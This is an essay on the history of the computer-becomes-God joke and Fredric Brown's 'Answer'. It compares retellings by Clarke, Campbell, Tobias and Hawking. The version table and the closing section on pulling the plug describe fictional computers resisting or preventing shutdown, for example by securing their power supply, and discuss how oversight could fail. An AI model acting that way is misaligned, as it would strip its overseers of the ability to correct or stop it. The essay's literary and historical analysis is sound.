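*The computer in science fiction*, an essay that tells the joke in four sentences, says that writers explored the idea in the fifties, "probably first" in "Answer". That is a reasonable guess, mainly because no printing of the joke from before September 1954 has turned up. This is fairly weak evidence, since a joke can go round laboratories for years before anyone prints it. An earlier printing might turn up in the newspapers and trade magazines of the late 1940s and early 1950s.

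The best evidence that the joke predates the story comes from the American scientist Alwyn Scott, in a 2000 book review quoted on the web page *Inventing Gods*. Scott describes the years after engineers in Philadelphia unveiled ENIAC, a 30-ton computer, in 1946, when journalists began writing about "giant brains". He recalls "a widely circulated joke from those days" in which the machine clicks and clacks for several tense minutes before a card pops out reading "There is now". If his memory is right, the joke may be up to eight years older than the story. But he was writing about half a century later, and he mentions no printed source. "Those days" is also vague, and because ENIAC ran until October 1955, a joke from its working life could still be younger than *Angels and Spaceships*.

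Dates like this are easy to misremember. In *The Mind of the Machine* (*Playboy*, 1968), Arthur C. Clarke called "Answer" "the most famous short science-fiction story of our age" and said that Brown had written it almost twenty years before. The gap was actually fourteen years, so Clarke was off by about five, even though he was remembering a colleague's story. A similar mistake by Scott could date a joke from 1954 or 1955 to 1949 or 1950.

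Broderick tried to use the punched cards as evidence, suggesting that the story might be older than the routine use of Hollerith cards, the standard type. Chuck Kuecker (2002) pointed out the next day that the United States census had used them in 1890. Broderick answered that he meant cards in computers, and he cited a history in which the 80-column card dominates the market from about the 1950s. The cards are not conclusive evidence, because ENIAC already read its data from punched cards and punched its results on them, so engineers could have told the joke with a card in 1946. Tellers also change the equipment. *UNIVAC's birthday* (2025), a blog post for the anniversary of an early commercial computer, tells the joke about UNIVAC and has it spit out "a little card", although UNIVAC was designed around magnetic tape.

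The wording doesn't show who borrowed from whom. Brown's machine says "Yes, now there is a God", while the joke nearly always has "There is now". The difference might point to a separate origin, but it could also come from people retelling the story from memory. Even people who certainly know the story shorten the line. Schlock Value's review of "Answer" gives it as "There is now!", and Clarke has "Now there is." "There is now" also works better aloud because it ends on the surprising word, "now", which comes second in Brown's sentence.

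People who worked with computers had the chance to pick up the story. Marcia Ascher's *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (1962) surveyed computer fiction for the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*, and its bibliography shows that the magazine also printed such fiction, including Clarke's "The Nine Billion Names of God" in February 1957. John Van Gardner's *The Funnies*, a page of reminiscences about working on IBM machines, includes an "early computer joke" set in the early 1960s, about a computer with infinite memory and no delay in reaching it. Rough Type's *The machines are taking over* quotes a magazine writer named Young, who reports that computer designers now tell the story "only as a macabre joke". In Young's version, a weary programmer gets fed up with tending a machine that is always right and asks the question to see whether it is really so smart.

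By 1968 Clarke thought it "high time" that Brown got some credit from the journalists who "endlessly rediscover and quote him". Science fiction readers did credit him. In the November 1986 issue of the games magazine *White Dwarf*, the British critic David Langford reviewed *Omega*, Raymond Leonard's novel about a supercomputer that humanity builds to fix its problems. He complained that the book took "endless pages" to reach "the timeworn punchline of Fredric Brown's one-pager", which every fan knew.

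Brown's story is therefore the oldest version with a firm date, and it probably came first. But the surviving evidence would be much the same if Brown had heard the joke at a party and added the ceremony, the planets and the lightning.

### Older machines and older oracles

The idea of a machine that turns on its maker is older than Brown's story. Ascher traces it back to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), where a philosopher warns that machines may evolve consciousness and enslave humanity, and the country destroys all its machinery. In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", which Ascher dates to 1893 in one place and 1894 in another, an automatic chess player loses a game and strangles the man who built it. Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926) is closer to Brown's story. A scientist makes a metal brain conscious, and while he is away it builds giants three hundred feet high to take over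 the world.

The question-and-answer form is older still. Clarke's *Playboy* essay recalls the legend of the brazen head, usually linked with the medieval Friar Bacon, which could answer any question about the past, present or future. Clarke adds that, as with other oracles, people might not like the answer. Dwar Reyn's question fits that tradition. Brown also wasn't the first to pair God with a machine. Nigel Balchin published "God and the Machine" in 1951, but it is about a computer that plays draughts and sometimes cheats when losing.

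"Answer" may be new in how it combines two old ideas, the oracle and the rebellious machine. An oracle normally reports on something outside itself, and a rebellious machine normally rebels by attacking somebody. Brown's machine becomes the answer to the question, so its reply also begins its rebellion. As far as Ascher's summaries show, none of the earlier stories in her survey does this.

Ascher thought that by 1962 rebellion was no longer a major theme in stories about computers. She suggested this was partly because writers don't usually let computers move about freely, so the rebels should be robots, and Isaac Asimov's "Laws of Robotics" had encouraged writers to make robots obedient. Brown's machine doesn't need to move, because the lightning strikes at the switch. His story would have been a good exception to discuss, but she leaves it out, and the "Answer" in her survey is Hal Clement's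 story of the same name.

She does describe one later story that is built rather like Brown's. In J. Anthony Laguna's "The Predicting Machine", which *Computers and Automation* printed in May 1959, the United Nations asks a computer to describe the world in the year 2200. It replies, "One world under God." Further questions bring out the reason, "Homo Sapiens extinct." Laguna may have known "Answer" or the joke, but both of those end with a God who has just arrived, whereas "The Predicting Machine" ends with a grim explanation of a comforting religious phrase.

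### What the tellers change

Brown's machine answers immediately, but most tellers add a delay. Van Gardner's machine runs for a few seconds, and the blogger's UNIVAC hums for several minutes. Someone telling the joke aloud can manage a pause with flashing lights more easily than Brown's sentence about the speed of the reply.

In *Joseph Campbell and the Power of Myth* (1988), a television conversation, the journalist Bill Moyers prompts the mythologist Joseph Campbell with a story about, "I think, President Eisenhower". Campbell then describes Eisenhower putting the question to a room full of computers, which take about ten minutes to answer. Neither man mentions Brown, and neither seems to offer the scene as history. The story didn't frighten Campbell, who had just bought a computer and, speaking as an authority on gods, identified it as an Old Testament god "with a lot of rules, and no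 mercy."

The American finance writer Andrew Tobias tells a more elaborate version in *Does God Exist?* (1996). Scientists at Princeton put the question to the university's largest computer, which reports "not enough processing power". They link virtually all the world's supercomputers and get the same message. Adding tens of millions of personal computers through the internet also fails. Finally they connect the chips in every appliance, carburettor and digital watch on Earth ("Don't ask me how. This is a joke"), and the answer is, "There is now."

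Tobias calls this an old joke, but the internet part must have been fairly new. It also restores Brown's idea of making God by joining computers, which most versions lose by starting with one very big machine. The repeated error message is much closer to the refrain of Asimov's "The Last Question" than to anything in Brown. A teller may have mixed the two stories together, or simply followed the habit of letting things fail a few times before the punchline.

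Most people who tell the story leave out the switch. The physicist Stephen Hawking kept a form of it both times he told the story, first to the comedian John Oliver in June 2014, in Last Week Tonight's *Stephen Hawking Extended Interview*, and then in his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018). Shortform's *Top Quotes From Brief Answers to the Big Questions* reproduces the passage with the joke.

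| Version | Who asks | The machine | The reply | The switch or plug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, 1954 | Dwar Reyn | The joined computers of ninety-six billion planets | "Yes, now there is a God" | Lightning fuses the switch shut |
| Clarke in *Playboy*, 1968 | Somebody unnamed | A supercomputer | "Now there is" | The machine secures its power supply before it replies |
| Campbell in *Joseph Campbell and the Power of Myth*, 1988 | President Eisenhower | A room full of computers | "Now there is" | None |
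| Tobias, 1996 | Scientists at Princeton | Every chip on Earth | "There is now" | None |
| The punch-card joke that Broderick corrected, 2002 | A technician | The most powerful computer in the world | "THERE IS NOW" | None |
| Hawking on Last Week Tonight, 2014 | Scientists | An intelligent computer | "There is now" | Lightning strikes the plug |
| Hawking's book, as Shortform quotes it, 2018 | "People" | A computer | "There is now" | The computer fuses the plug |

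Hawking's second version removes the lightning and the doubt about who sent it. Its verb "fuse" is awkward for British readers because it can also mean to blow a fuse. British plugs contain fuses, so blowing one would have turned the computer off.

### Could somebody just pull the plug?

On 31 August 1961, seven years after Brown's story, the *Ithaca Journal* in New York State ran an editorial called "A Hank of Wire", which Ascher quotes in her survey. The editorial reassured readers who had "uneasy feelings" about machines taking over the world that "one can always pull out the plug". It also asked who but a science fiction writer would venture to predict what lay ahead. In "Answer", Brown had already imagined a computer that could not be switched off.

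After Hawking warned that artificial intelligence might improve itself and "outsmart us all", Oliver raised the editorial's point by asking why Oliver couldn't fight back by unplugging the robot. Hawking answered with the story. Oliver called it the most terrifying one he had ever heard, and Hawking said, "Yes." When Oliver wondered whether he was talking to Hawking or to a sentient computer that had taken over his voice, Hawking replied, "Both of us." Flavorwire's *The Computer Believes It's God* says that Hawking's speech device helped the jokes by making everything sound deadpan. It must have helped this one too, since the story's last line is spoken by a computer.

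The story works quite well as a reply to the editorial's claim that a person can "always" pull the plug. That is true only if somebody sees the danger in time, can get to the plug and is willing to pull it, and if the machine has done nothing to prevent it. The editorial takes all of this for granted. Dwar Ev sees the danger within seconds, is standing a step or so from the switch and is willing to use it. He fails because the machine, if it sent the lightning, was able to stop him. A reader who had never thought about whether the machine could prevent it will probably notice that condition now.

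The story isn't evidence about whether a real machine would meet or break the condition. Brown chose to make the lightning strike, and other writers let people win. The brain in "The Metal Giants" is destroyed before it can conquer the world, but that isn't a reason for reassurance either. To judge a real case, one would have to know what the machine could control, how it got its power and whether it had any reason to resist. Hawking's remark about outsmarting people is relevant, since a cleverer machine might foresee someone reaching for the switch, but cleverness alone wouldn't give it the means to stop them.

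Some retellings suggest less miraculous ways for the plug to fail. Clarke's machine makes sure that people no longer control its power supply before it announces that it is God. This is more sensible than what Brown's machine does, which is to give itself away while the switch still works. Clarke's essay also quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wondered whether people could keep control of machines cleverer than themselves, "assuming that we would want to", a phrase Clarke found ominous. If people came to rely on a machine for everything, they might not pull the plug even if it worked.

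Tobias's version hints at the same problem, but as a joke. When his scientists borrow the world's supercomputers for an hour, shops can't approve credit cards and commerce stops. By the end their God is running on every personal computer and wristwatch on the planet, so no single switch can turn it off. Brown's machine links the computers of ninety-six billion planets but has only one switch, which lets Dwar Ev try to shut it off and lets a single bolt of lightning stop him.
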